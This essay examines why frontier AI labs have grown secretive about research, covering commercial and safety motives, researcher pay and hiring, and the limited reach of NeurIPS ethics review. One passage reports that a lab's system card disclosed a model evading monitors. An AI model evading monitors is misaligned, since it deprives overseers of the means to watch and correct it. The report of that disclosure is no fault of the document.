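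The safety case does not justify secrecy about everything. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework left out benefits of open science such as economic growth and scientific progress, and they warned that it should be only one input to a publication policy. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He also suggested that a company could publish while advanced AI was far off and stop later, much as Sutskever had proposed in his 2016 email. But he pointed out that a company's early openness is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI if it can stop sharing whenever it likes.

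### What critics say secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a company's claims hard to check. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Until OpenAI published these measurements, outsiders could use its products but had no direct way to see this acceleration in its base models.

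*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) calls private development inside AI companies a serious threat to society. Bostrom had suggested that outside scrutiny might help safety in particular, because a company gets plenty of objective feedback about what its model can do but can more easily deceive itself about whether the model is safe. But he also pointed out that outsiders who can study a system can make it more powerful, so access helps on balance only if they contribute more to safety than to capabilities.

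Other critics worry about concentrated power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were justifiably afraid of a few people having the power to create human-level AI and determine its values. Elon Musk had given a similar reason for founding OpenAI. Yann LeCun, quoted by CSET, argued that people will soon get most of their information through proprietary systems, which he considered a greater short-term danger than misuse of open-source ones. He was defending open models, which give outsiders much more than a paper does.

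Publishing methods would not spread power evenly, though. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a *Science* article that found companies increasingly dominant in computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. Bostrom noted that computing power would matter more if everyone had the same algorithms. Influence would then go to those who could afford the computing power. A university with GPT-6 Astra's training recipe might not be able to train the model, but it could still check the company's claims, test the ideas on a smaller scale and teach them to students.

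Secrecy might intensify the race it is supposed to slow, because a company that cannot see its rivals' progress may assume they are ahead and hurry. Bostrom also thought developers would have less reason to put speed ahead of safety if they expected to share in the benefits even after losing the race. But he argues in the same paper that publishing methods narrows the gap between competitors. The two arguments are compatible if companies share their progress and safety plans but keep their training methods secret.

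### Lawsuits and slow reviews

Copyright law gives companies a separate reason to hide their training data, since copyright holders can use a published description in court. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, filed in June 2023, two authors used figures from the GPT-3 paper to estimate that OpenAI had trained on about 294,000 titles in a collection called Books2, and they argued that only pirate libraries offered so many. The next month, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, three authors cited Meta's first Llama paper, which named Books3, a dataset that included pirated books.

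Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after writers sued it for copyright infringement in *Kadrey*, and the accompanying paper did not name its datasets. Meta had presumably written most of the paper by then, so the omission was probably not a response to that suit. But legal risk does fit a wider pattern, in which Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI have all described the architecture of open-weight models in detail without listing the training datasets. These companies can hardly have withheld the data because they thought the models too dangerous to share, since they released the models. They may also see their choice of data as a competitive advantage. Neither legal risk nor competition stopped them from publishing parameter counts, which are of little use in a copyright case.

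Slow peer review is a weaker explanation. It may lead a company that releases a new product every few months to skip conferences, but the company can still share its research immediately in a preprint, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### Telling the motives apart

The two main motives make the same prediction about methods that make training cheaper, but they differ on some other kinds of information.

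| | Commercial motive | Safety motive | What the labs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training methods | Withhold | Withhold | Mostly withhold |
| Results that make the lab's own model look bad | Withhold | Publish | Mixed |
| Safety findings | Publish unless they hurt sales or help rivals | Publish | Publish many |
| Names of datasets | Withhold | Publish, except for dangerous material | Mostly withhold |
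| Timing of delayed papers | Wait until rivals gain little | Wait until defences are ready | Google has waited for a product or a fixed period |

Google's timing is the clearest evidence of a commercial motive. Under Jeff Dean's 2023 rule, Google delayed papers until the research had been used in a product. The delay does not make a method safer, but it lets Google profit from it first. A fixed six-month embargo is a poor safety measure, because some dangers pass sooner and others last longer. Safety also cannot explain DeepMind's reported decision to block an unflattering comparison of Gemini with GPT-4.

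OpenAI has a better record of publishing embarrassing results. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model evaded monitors, which a purely commercial publisher would have been tempted to leave out. Disclosure can also be good for business, because customers and governments want to know about such weaknesses, and the company chooses the wording in a system card.

Safety research has gaps as well. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, out of 9,439 on generative AI. They found too little research on several risks of models in everyday use, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), persuasive features and copyright. Companies have commercial reasons to avoid all three subjects. Outside researchers may neglect them because they lack data on how people use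 the models.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's negotiations with outside evaluators show that safety information can be hard to separate from commercial secrets. Both companies promised in September 2026 that evaluators could publish their main findings independently. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both had sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets. Another person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

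Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of Reuters' account, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, though it kept a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and usually removed only secret details. If Reuters' sources are right, the companies' worry about rivals could have kept safety findings from the public.

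Withholding a product is more convincing evidence of a safety motive than withholding a paper, because the company gives up revenue. Anthropic withheld the original Claude in 2022. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies worry about models they have not yet released. But employees' fears are not company policy, and a company may also delay a model because it is too expensive to run. A company that sells a model may still have sincere safety concerns about publishing how it was made. The company can refuse dangerous requests and ban abusive users on its own service, but it cannot do either when someone else trains a model from the published method.

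Anthropic's decision to publish Constitutional AI in 2022, despite the method's commercial value, also suggests a safety motive. Publishing it probably gave up less commercial advantage than it would today, because Anthropic was not yet selling a chatbot to the public. Either safety or commercial interest could explain the company's refusal to publish capabilities research.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was unusually explicit about competition in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the post in which OpenAI released its log-perplexity figures. He wrote that publication gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of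 Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing the figures despite a real disadvantage to itself. The disadvantage was limited, however, because competitors learned how fast OpenAI's models were improving but not how to train one. The figures also made OpenAI's recent progress look very impressive, which could help it attract investors and recruits.

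## Do frontier researchers still need conference papers for their careers?

In the 2010s companies offered researchers the freedom to publish along with a salary. If researchers will now give up that freedom for enough money, labs can keep their methods secret and still hire, and a rejection at NeurIPS hurts their staff's careers less than it used to. Economists have tried to estimate how much extra pay researchers would need to give up publishing, mostly by studying biologists.

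### What biologists gave up to publish

Comparing the salaries of different scientists doesn't reveal the price of publishing, because the ablest people tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got around this by studying postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and comparing each person's offers with one another. In simplified form, he estimated

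ln *w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b* × *S*ᵢⱼ + error

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the salary in offer *j* to scientist *i*, and *S*ᵢⱼ measures how far the job lets that person take part in science, for instance by publishing. The term *a*ᵢ is the same for all of one person's offers, so it absorbs how able employers think that person is.

Stern found that jobs with more science paid less. The result held when he looked only at jobs outside universities, but it depended on controlling for differences between individual researchers. Economists who cite the study usually put the discount for being able to publish at roughly 20% to 25% of salary. The sample was small, and an average can hide large differences between people.

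Later surveys found that scientists differ in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in company jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Some cared very little about publishing, and a few seemed to regard it as a burden. More able scientists generally wanted more money to give it up. Sauermann and Roach also surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), and found that some were unwilling to give up publishing.

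Some scientists want to publish their results for the sake of science, while others want papers that will help them get a better job. Sauermann and Roach point out that people in the second group may accept a lower salary now but later expect a higher one or leave.

If Stern's estimate holds for AI, a lab that forbids publishing has to pay 25% to 33% more than one that allows it (1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33). Judging by the surveys, it would probably also have trouble hiring the best people.

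### Pay has risen much more than that

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* cites a New York Times estimate that DeepMind's staffing costs were about $345,000 per employee in 2014. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay alone averaged $1.5 million across roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. That is more than three times DeepMind's 2014 figure even after inflation, although much of it depends on what OpenAI's shares turn out to be worth.

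Individual offers can be far higher, but the largest are hard to verify. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI salaries, reports that a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed the offers. It also reports that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. In China, annual packages for elite specialists have reached 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

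Universities can't match these sums. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census records of their jobs and earnings. Between 2001 and 2021, pay at the top 1% level rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars. Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, and they wrote 65% fewer papers a year. Most of those moves came before the labs tightened their publication rules, so much of the drop in papers probably reflects new duties and priorities rather than a ban.

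High pay does not prove that labs are paying researchers to give up publishing. Meta made some of the highest offers even though it had published more about its models than OpenAI had. 宁明亮's simpler explanation is that an employer bids according to what it would lose if a rival hired the same person. A failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan, so somebody who prevents one is worth several million. To measure how much the freedom to publish affects pay in AI, an economist would need offers from an open lab and a closed lab to the same researcher, and nobody seems to have collected them.

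### Where DeepMind's researchers went

DeepMind tightened its publication rules while its competitors were recruiting heavily, so its staffing record offers a rough test. The data firm Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan reports that, by Zeki's figures, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two for each departure in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from almost half in 2022–23 to less than a fifth in 2025–26.

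Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the new rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The five current and former employees who discussed the departures with Nolan gave other reasons: cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might rise sharply when those companies went public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 were suddenly building products for Google.

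Where the leavers went makes it even less likely that publication rules were the main cause. Over twelve months, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic generally doesn't publish capabilities research, yet in 2025 it hired 22 people for each one it lost. A researcher who mainly wanted to publish new training methods would be unlikely to choose it. Someone who wanted to publish safety research might, and Zeki's figures don't separate the two groups.

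Anthropic's success also fits poorly with Sauermann and Roach's warning that companies are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. Access to computing power may be part of the reason. 孙欣 (2026) reports in *AI人才薪酬飙升* that leading AI researchers in China usually care more about computing power, data, technical direction and the quality of their boss than about pay. A lab with enormous computing resources can let researchers run experiments that no university could afford, which may make up for not being able to publish them.

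These staffing counts depend heavily on whom they include. Zeki reports three arrivals per departure at Meta in 2025, whereas a different dataset that 宁明亮 cites shows Meta hiring 778 research scientists in a year and losing 785. The same dataset puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, but hiring alone would have brought it below one year even if nobody had left. Anthropic's research staff had grown by about 150%, so at least 60% of them must have joined within the year.

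### What the labs look for in applicants

OpenAI still mentions papers when it advertises research jobs, but it accepts alternatives. Its *Research Scientist* posting gives first-author publications as one example of a record of new ideas. Its *Research Scientist, PhD* (2026), for people who have recently finished a doctorate or are about to, offers base pay of $250,000 to $380,000 plus equity. Its *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026) is for a small group of students and recent graduates, who start with a month of research training and earn a base salary of $295,000. Anthropic also advertises research jobs in model training, and gives general advice to applicants in *Shape how AI meets the world*.

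| Job | Evidence of ability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, research scientist | First-author publications or projects |
| OpenAI, research scientist with a new doctorate | First-author publications, open-source projects or significant technical contributions |
| OpenAI, early-career group | Success in elite competitions and challenges |
| Anthropic, technical staff in general | Independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work |
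| Anthropic, model-training research | An advanced degree, a record of building complex systems and experience with deep learning software |

A company's listed qualifications are only a rough guide to whom it hires. Even when a listing accepts either a paper or a project, most successful candidates may have papers. Anthropic says that about half its technical staff have doctorates and that about half had no machine learning experience before they joined. These groups may overlap, since a physicist could belong to both. The share of recent hires with a first-author conference paper would be a better measure, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish it. The count of eight OpenAI employees with five or more qualifying papers covers only work done at the company, so it doesn't show what employees had published before they joined.

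Anthropic also distinguishes less sharply between researchers and engineers than a university would. It told applicants on an older careers page, *Join the team*, that both had the title "Member of Technical Staff" and that engineers were often first authors on its papers.

According to 孙欣, a doctoral graduate of one of China's nine most elite universities who had papers at top conferences could get a top offer in 2023, but by 2026 companies were competing hardest for people who could build AI agents into everyday work. Employers in China still set the pay of ordinary AI researchers, typically two to three million yuan a year, by their best-known papers and their experience on major projects, according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

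### What an acceptance does for a student

The best evidence that an acceptance itself helps people get jobs comes from ICLR, which makes both accepted and rejected papers public. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tests whether acceptance made authors more likely to move to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta or Microsoft. It tracks about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020.

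Accepted authors had written better papers on average and were more likely to have already worked at one of these companies, so comparing them directly with rejected authors would have exaggerated the effect. The researchers estimated each author's chance of acceptance, *p*, from the reviewers' scores and the author's background and job history, and gave each rejected author a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance had a weight of 4, while one with a 20% chance had a weight of 0.25. After weighting, the rejected group closely resembled the accepted group, and the researchers compared how the two groups' careers changed after the decision.

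Among authors who weren't already at one of the six companies, acceptance raised the chance of working there by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. Students and postdocs gained the most, and they also became 10 points more likely to join one of ICLR's sponsors within three years. Acceptance helped male students move to the six companies and female students get tenure-track jobs at universities.

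The comparison is convincing because decisions on middling papers are partly luck, but the scores and job histories may not capture every relevant difference. The data also predate the labs' retreat, and the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Acceptance may help less with employers that now give a competition result or a piece of software as much weight as an accepted paper.

Students probably still lose a lot if a conference rejects their paper (the *v* in the earlier formula). Some need papers to finish a doctorate, and most will apply to many employers besides the frontier labs. A conference's ethics rules can therefore influence what future lab researchers do at university, before they have access to a frontier model.

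### Established staff

A researcher who already works at a frontier lab can show ability without papers, at least to colleagues and competitors. Much of the most valuable knowledge is about what went wrong in training runs and how to fix it. 华尔街见闻 reported one recruiter's estimate that about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. Candidates sometimes explain their team's methods to a competitor as early as the interview. An employer who wants this knowledge has little use for a list of publications. Secrecy makes the knowledge scarcer and the people who have it more expensive to hire.

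Researchers without that kind of experience have more reason to worry. One DeepMind scientist told the Financial Times that not being allowed to publish was a "career killer", according to ITdaily. Wu (2024) found that among computer scientists with doctorates, those with a new paper changed companies more often than coworkers without one, presumably because other employers could see their work. Managers might see the risk of losing staff as another reason not to approve papers.

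Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the six large companies who published were neither more nor less likely to stay than those who didn't. This finding doesn't cover promotion or the option of returning to a university, where hiring committees still count papers. Foreign staff may also need papers for a visa. The American O-1A visa for people of extraordinary ability recognises eight kinds of evidence, including scholarly articles and reviewing other people's work, and an applicant normally needs three. A high salary and an essential role at a distinguished organisation also count, so a well-paid researcher at a frontier lab might need only one more.

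Some people have left companies over limits on what they could publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for very capable AI, resigned in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He thought companies could reasonably impose some constraints, and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had become too much for him. He also wanted to be more independent of the industry he was writing about.

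The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in 2025. In December of that year, Wired reported that he had told colleagues in a parting message about a growing tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to release findings about AI's economic harms, but the company disputed this.

The best-known case at Google is that of Timnit Gebru, who left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The paper appeared at an academic conference the following March.

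Brundage, Cunningham and Gebru all wanted to write about AI's effects on society or how to govern it, not better ways to train models. Capabilities researchers may leave for similar reasons without saying so, especially if a new employer or valuable shares give them reason to be discreet. But there seems to be clearer public evidence that companies have lost people over suppressed criticism and policy research than over secret training methods.

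### Senior figures

For the most famous researchers, one more accepted paper makes almost no difference. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Dean expected more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries outside a public company. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. His departure suggests that scientific freedom still matters to people who no longer need papers, though it is hardly a protest against Google's stricter publishing rule, which he imposed himself in 2023.

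David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, according to Nolan. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors and a co-leader of Gemini, went from Google to OpenAI in June 2026. Both men owe much of their reputation to published research, but their most famous papers are years old. A student starting at a closed lab today may never be able to build a public reputation this way.

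### Credit without a conference

Researchers can now become well known without a conference paper. In December 2024 Keller Jordan described a new optimiser called Muon in a blog post, after testing it in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. He later joined OpenAI, and Moonshot adapted Muon to train Kimi K2. Engineers could run the code and check whether it sped up training, which was better evidence than a reviewer's score would have been.

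Product launches and technical reports also give people credit. OpenAI has put researchers on camera to present new models. Guo Daya, who was listed first on DeepSeek's R1 paper, joined ByteDance in 2026 for a package that 孙欣 says was reportedly in the range of 100 million yuan a year. R1 had been famous for months by the time *Nature* published the paper. 华尔街见闻 notes that the author list of Moonshot's Kimi K3 report includes a contributor who had recently arrived from a competitor. A long author list shows who worked on a model but little about what each person did.

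Some results are so easy to check that conference review would add little except delay. In July 2026, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, first appeared in a tweet. Anthropic's model Fable had produced it. The conjecture says that if a polynomial function's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial function can always reverse it. A function that meets this condition but sends two different inputs to the same output refutes the conjecture. Anyone with algebra software can check such an example quickly, and the mathematician Terence Tao soon published an explanation of this one.

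Readers can't check a lab's claim about a training method if the lab keeps the code and data to itself, so a tweet about it brings attention but gives them little reason to believe it. Conference reviewers may not be able to repeat a huge training run either, but they can ask for missing comparisons and reject claims that go beyond the evidence. Peer review is therefore still useful to a researcher who wants experts to take a hard-to-check result seriously.

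### Why labs still go to NeurIPS

NeurIPS had 15,390 attendees in 2022 and about 26,400 registrations in 2025, an increase of roughly 70% during the years when the labs became much more secretive. About 24,500 of the 2025 registrations were to attend in San Diego. Attendance would probably have grown with the field whatever the labs did, but their secrecy clearly did not drive most attendees away.

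Companies attend conferences partly to recruit. *My Trip to NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes the recruiting in the exhibition hall as surprisingly open, with stalls offering puzzles, snacks, free coffee and robots, and sometimes invitations to parties. A physical jobs board in the corridor was constantly crowded. About half the companies in the hall were in finance, and the others included frontier labs, start-ups and science ventures.

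The trading firms Citadel and Jump Trading were among the top tier of exhibitors at NeurIPS in 2025. Trading firms make money from methods they keep secret, so they have little reason to publish their best research. They pay to be at NeurIPS because thousands of people with the right skills attend, and a frontier lab can likewise recruit there without publishing its best research.

Conference papers still help a company recruit. They give students a reason to talk to the company's researchers and show applicants that publication is at least possible there. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* analyzes 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. It finds that companies trying to hire AI researchers published more, mainly in the fields where they were hiring, but chose less commercially valuable work to publish. A lab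 can therefore send papers on theory, safety or smaller models to NeurIPS, get the publicity, and keep its best training methods to itself.

A lab's researchers may want to attend conferences to see friends, hear about new work or look for another job. They don't need an accepted paper for any of this. People can register for NeurIPS without one, and a company can rent a stand without submitting anything for review.

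## Can conference ethics rules reach work that is never submitted?

A frontier lab can recruit at NeurIPS and send its staff there without submitting its best research, and the conference can apply its ethics rules only to papers it receives. To see how much this limits a rule, take all the frontier capabilities research that would break it. The share of this research that the rule changes is its direct reach:

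*R* = *s* × *e* × *r*

Here *s* is the share that researchers submit, *e* is the chance that the conference notices a breach in a submitted paper and acts on it, and *r* is the chance that the penalty or the prospect of it changes what the authors do.

All the figures in this example are invented:

| | Submitted (*s*) | Enforced (*e*) | Conduct changes (*r*) | Projects changed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
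| Labs submit much of their best work | 40% | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| Labs submit very little of it | 2% | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| Very little submitted, enforcement doubled | 2% | 40% | 50% | 4 |
| Very little submitted, perfect enforcement | 2% | 100% | 50% | 10 |
| A fifth submitted, original enforcement | 20% | 20% | 50% | 20 |

A conference's direct reach can never exceed the share of relevant work that labs submit. Doubling enforcement doubles that reach, but when labs submit only 2% of the work, the gain is two projects in a thousand. Even a conference that caught every breach would then change only a quarter as many projects as a lax one did when labs submitted 40%. Stricter enforcement could also drive labs away. If doubling enforcement made them halve their submissions to 1%, the conference would be back at two projects in a thousand.

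Nobody seems to have measured *s*, and it differs from lab to lab. OpenAI presented GPT-3 at NeurIPS in 2020. In 2022 it presented InstructGPT there, describing how it had used human feedback to train the models that had become the default in its service for developers. DeepMind presented Chinchilla at the same meeting. Neither company seems to have presented the training recipe of a flagship model at a conference since then, and Anthropic seems never to have done so. Some capabilities research still reaches conferences, such as Google's papers on DiLoCo and on choosing training data. The NeurIPS fact sheet for 2025 lists *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, which modifies a central part of the transformer, among the year's best papers. Researchers who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models helped write it.

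A company chooses which work to submit, and it has little reason to submit anything that reviewers might object to or competitors might copy. The papers it does submit are therefore probably the ones that least need changing.

### The impact statements of 2020

Unsubmitted work was less of a problem in 2020, when NeurIPS introduced the broader impact statement. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 39% of those papers had at least one author from industry, and over 16% had at least one from Alphabet (including Google and DeepMind).

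Nearly everyone complied, though often briefly. Statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. About 10% of papers opted out, usually by saying the requirement did not apply to them, as NeurIPS allowed. Papers written entirely by company researchers opted out slightly less often than purely academic ones, at 7% against 11%, but that 7% is only eight papers. The GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

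Ashurst and colleagues think the statements were short partly because NeurIPS set no standard of quality and gave authors little reason to do more than the minimum. They cite a survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, in which the vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement and just under half less than one. After NeurIPS switched to a checklist in 2021, a discussion of harms also counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with anything they liked.

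Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Bias came up in 24% of them and privacy in 19%. Some authors mentioned no harm, and others declared that there was none. One team described the benefits of its work at length and then added that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses. About a quarter of the statements named somebody who should deal with the risks, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or other researchers.

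What authors wrote about efficiency matters most for capabilities research. Efficiency appeared in 30% of the statements, generally as a benefit, and 17 of the 300 presented the work as making a technology available to more people. One team pointed out that easier access also helps people who want to misuse a technology, which Nanayakkara and colleagues describe as something of an exception. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about publication implies that cheaper training is a risk for this reason. Most authors who had found a way to make models cheaper would have met the requirement by listing the saving as a benefit.

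Both studies cover only accepted papers and examine what authors wrote rather than what they did next. Prunkl and colleagues had hoped the requirement would change researchers' later choices of topic, but in 2021 it was too early to tell whether it would.

### How often NeurIPS acts on an ethics flag

Unlike a weak impact statement, a failed ethics review can lead to rejection. In 2020 the program chairs sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, choosing only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. Prunkl and colleagues report that the chairs rejected four of these and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic datasets.

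In 2021 NeurIPS extended ethics review to flagged papers of any technical quality, so that more authors would get advice. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally and rejected one. A separate track for datasets also rejected one paper, partly on ethical grounds.

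| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Ethics reviewers | Published outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 sent to advisers | Not given | 4 rejections, 7 conditional acceptances |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 105 | 1 rejection, 8 conditional acceptances |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 128 | Rejection or conditions recommended for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 396 | Not given |
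| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 377 | Not given |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not given | 641 | Not given |

The figures come from NeurIPS's own fact sheets and the chairs' reports. Those for 2022 to 2024 include the datasets track, while the submission counts for other years cover only the main track. For 2022, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported 500 flagged papers in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, but the following year's chairs reported 474.

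In 2020 and 2021, about one main-track submission in a thousand was rejected on ethical grounds or accepted conditionally. Other conferences also rarely recommend rejection. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the ethics committee recommended rejecting four of the 391 papers flagged at that year's main conference on language processing.

NeurIPS clearly missed some problems, so such numbers don't show that nearly every paper was harmless. In 2021 it gave 882 papers to two independent committees to test how consistent its reviewing was. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. So when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time. If every flag had been justified, and the committees had flagged papers independently, each would have caught roughly 13% of the papers that deserved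 a flag.

Many flags were not justified, however. Some reviewers used them for papers they disliked. Among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, the two reviewers agreed there was no issue in about 35% of cases and disagreed in another 26%. Discarding a third of the flags as mistaken would raise the estimated detection rate to about 20%. The numbers are too small for a precise figure, but the chairs also had direct evidence of missed papers. Late in the process, they searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and others using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

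NeurIPS was much more successful at getting authors to comply once it had set a condition. In 2021 all eight conditionally accepted papers met their conditions and appeared at the conference, so *r* may be close to one for modest demands. Larger demands can lead to rejection. The single main-track rejection came after the chairs decided that the authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final version was due.

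The chairs had chosen to be lenient. In 2021 they called ethics reviews "educational, not prohibitive", and in 2022 Luccioni and colleagues recommended guiding researchers rather than penalising them for important technical work. Under the 2026 rules, NeurIPS does not publicly label a paper as flagged, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to make the ethics review public. These rules protect people from unfair suspicion, but they also mean a company risks little embarrassment.

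Ethics reviewers also look for problems that a paper on training methods may not have. In 2021 they commonly objected to missing consent, poor treatment of crowdworkers, biometric surveillance, and attacks on public systems without proper warning to the operators. They also asked researchers who build text and image generators to discuss misinformation. But they would probably not flag a paper describing a cheaper way to train any large model, using lawful data and no human subjects. Even if the labs submitted all their capabilities research, reviewers would have few grounds under existing rules to act against most of it.

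A shortage of ethics reviewers is not the main obstacle. At the 2024 rate of 5.48%, reviewers would have flagged about 1,180 of the 2025 submissions. With two reviews per paper, each of the 641 ethics reviewers would have handled fewer than four papers on average, below the maximum of five that NeurIPS asked ethics reviewers to take in 2026.

The organisers are also willing to be strict. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes 11 cases in which the chairs overturned a decision on a paper because a co-author had been a grossly negligent reviewer. In the 2026 position paper track, the chairs decided to desk-reject 178 submissions over AI-written text. NeurIPS also demanded proof of substantial human involvement in another 123, which risked desk rejection without it. Both rules protect the conference's own processes, and the conference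 already holds the evidence. To judge whether a training method will do harm, however, the chairs would have to predict how other people will use it.

### Ethics review comes late

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set a deadline of 6 May for full papers and a date of 24 September for decisions. The main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July. Ethics reviewers therefore first saw a paper about two months after the deadline, after the authors had chosen their data, run their experiments and written up the results.

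Review can come too late to affect a commercial model. OpenAI let outside developers start using GPT-3 in June 2020, while NeurIPS was still reviewing the paper, and the conference took place in December. The reviewers could have rejected the paper, but they had no power over the service. Similarly, people already had the weights of DeepSeek's R1 when *Nature* reviewed the paper about it.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a Stanford University board that reviews projects before researchers have settled on their data and models. By contrast, most of the NeurIPS statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read concerned finished work, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when many projects were already well advanced.

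Conference ethics rules can influence research before it is submitted. The NeurIPS code dates from 2023, so a doctoral student starting a project today can avoid a questionable dataset because it might cause trouble at review. But this depends on the student expecting to submit the work. A team training a lab's next flagship model knows from the start that it won't submit the training recipe to a conference, so it has no review to prepare for.

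### Influence without a submission

A conference could still influence unsubmitted work through the people and ideas that move between conferences and labs. The most specific evidence is a report by Luccioni and colleagues that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. An internal review can examine a project before training begins and can cover work the company will never publish. If NeurIPS did help create such reviews, it may have influenced far more company research this way than by rejecting papers.

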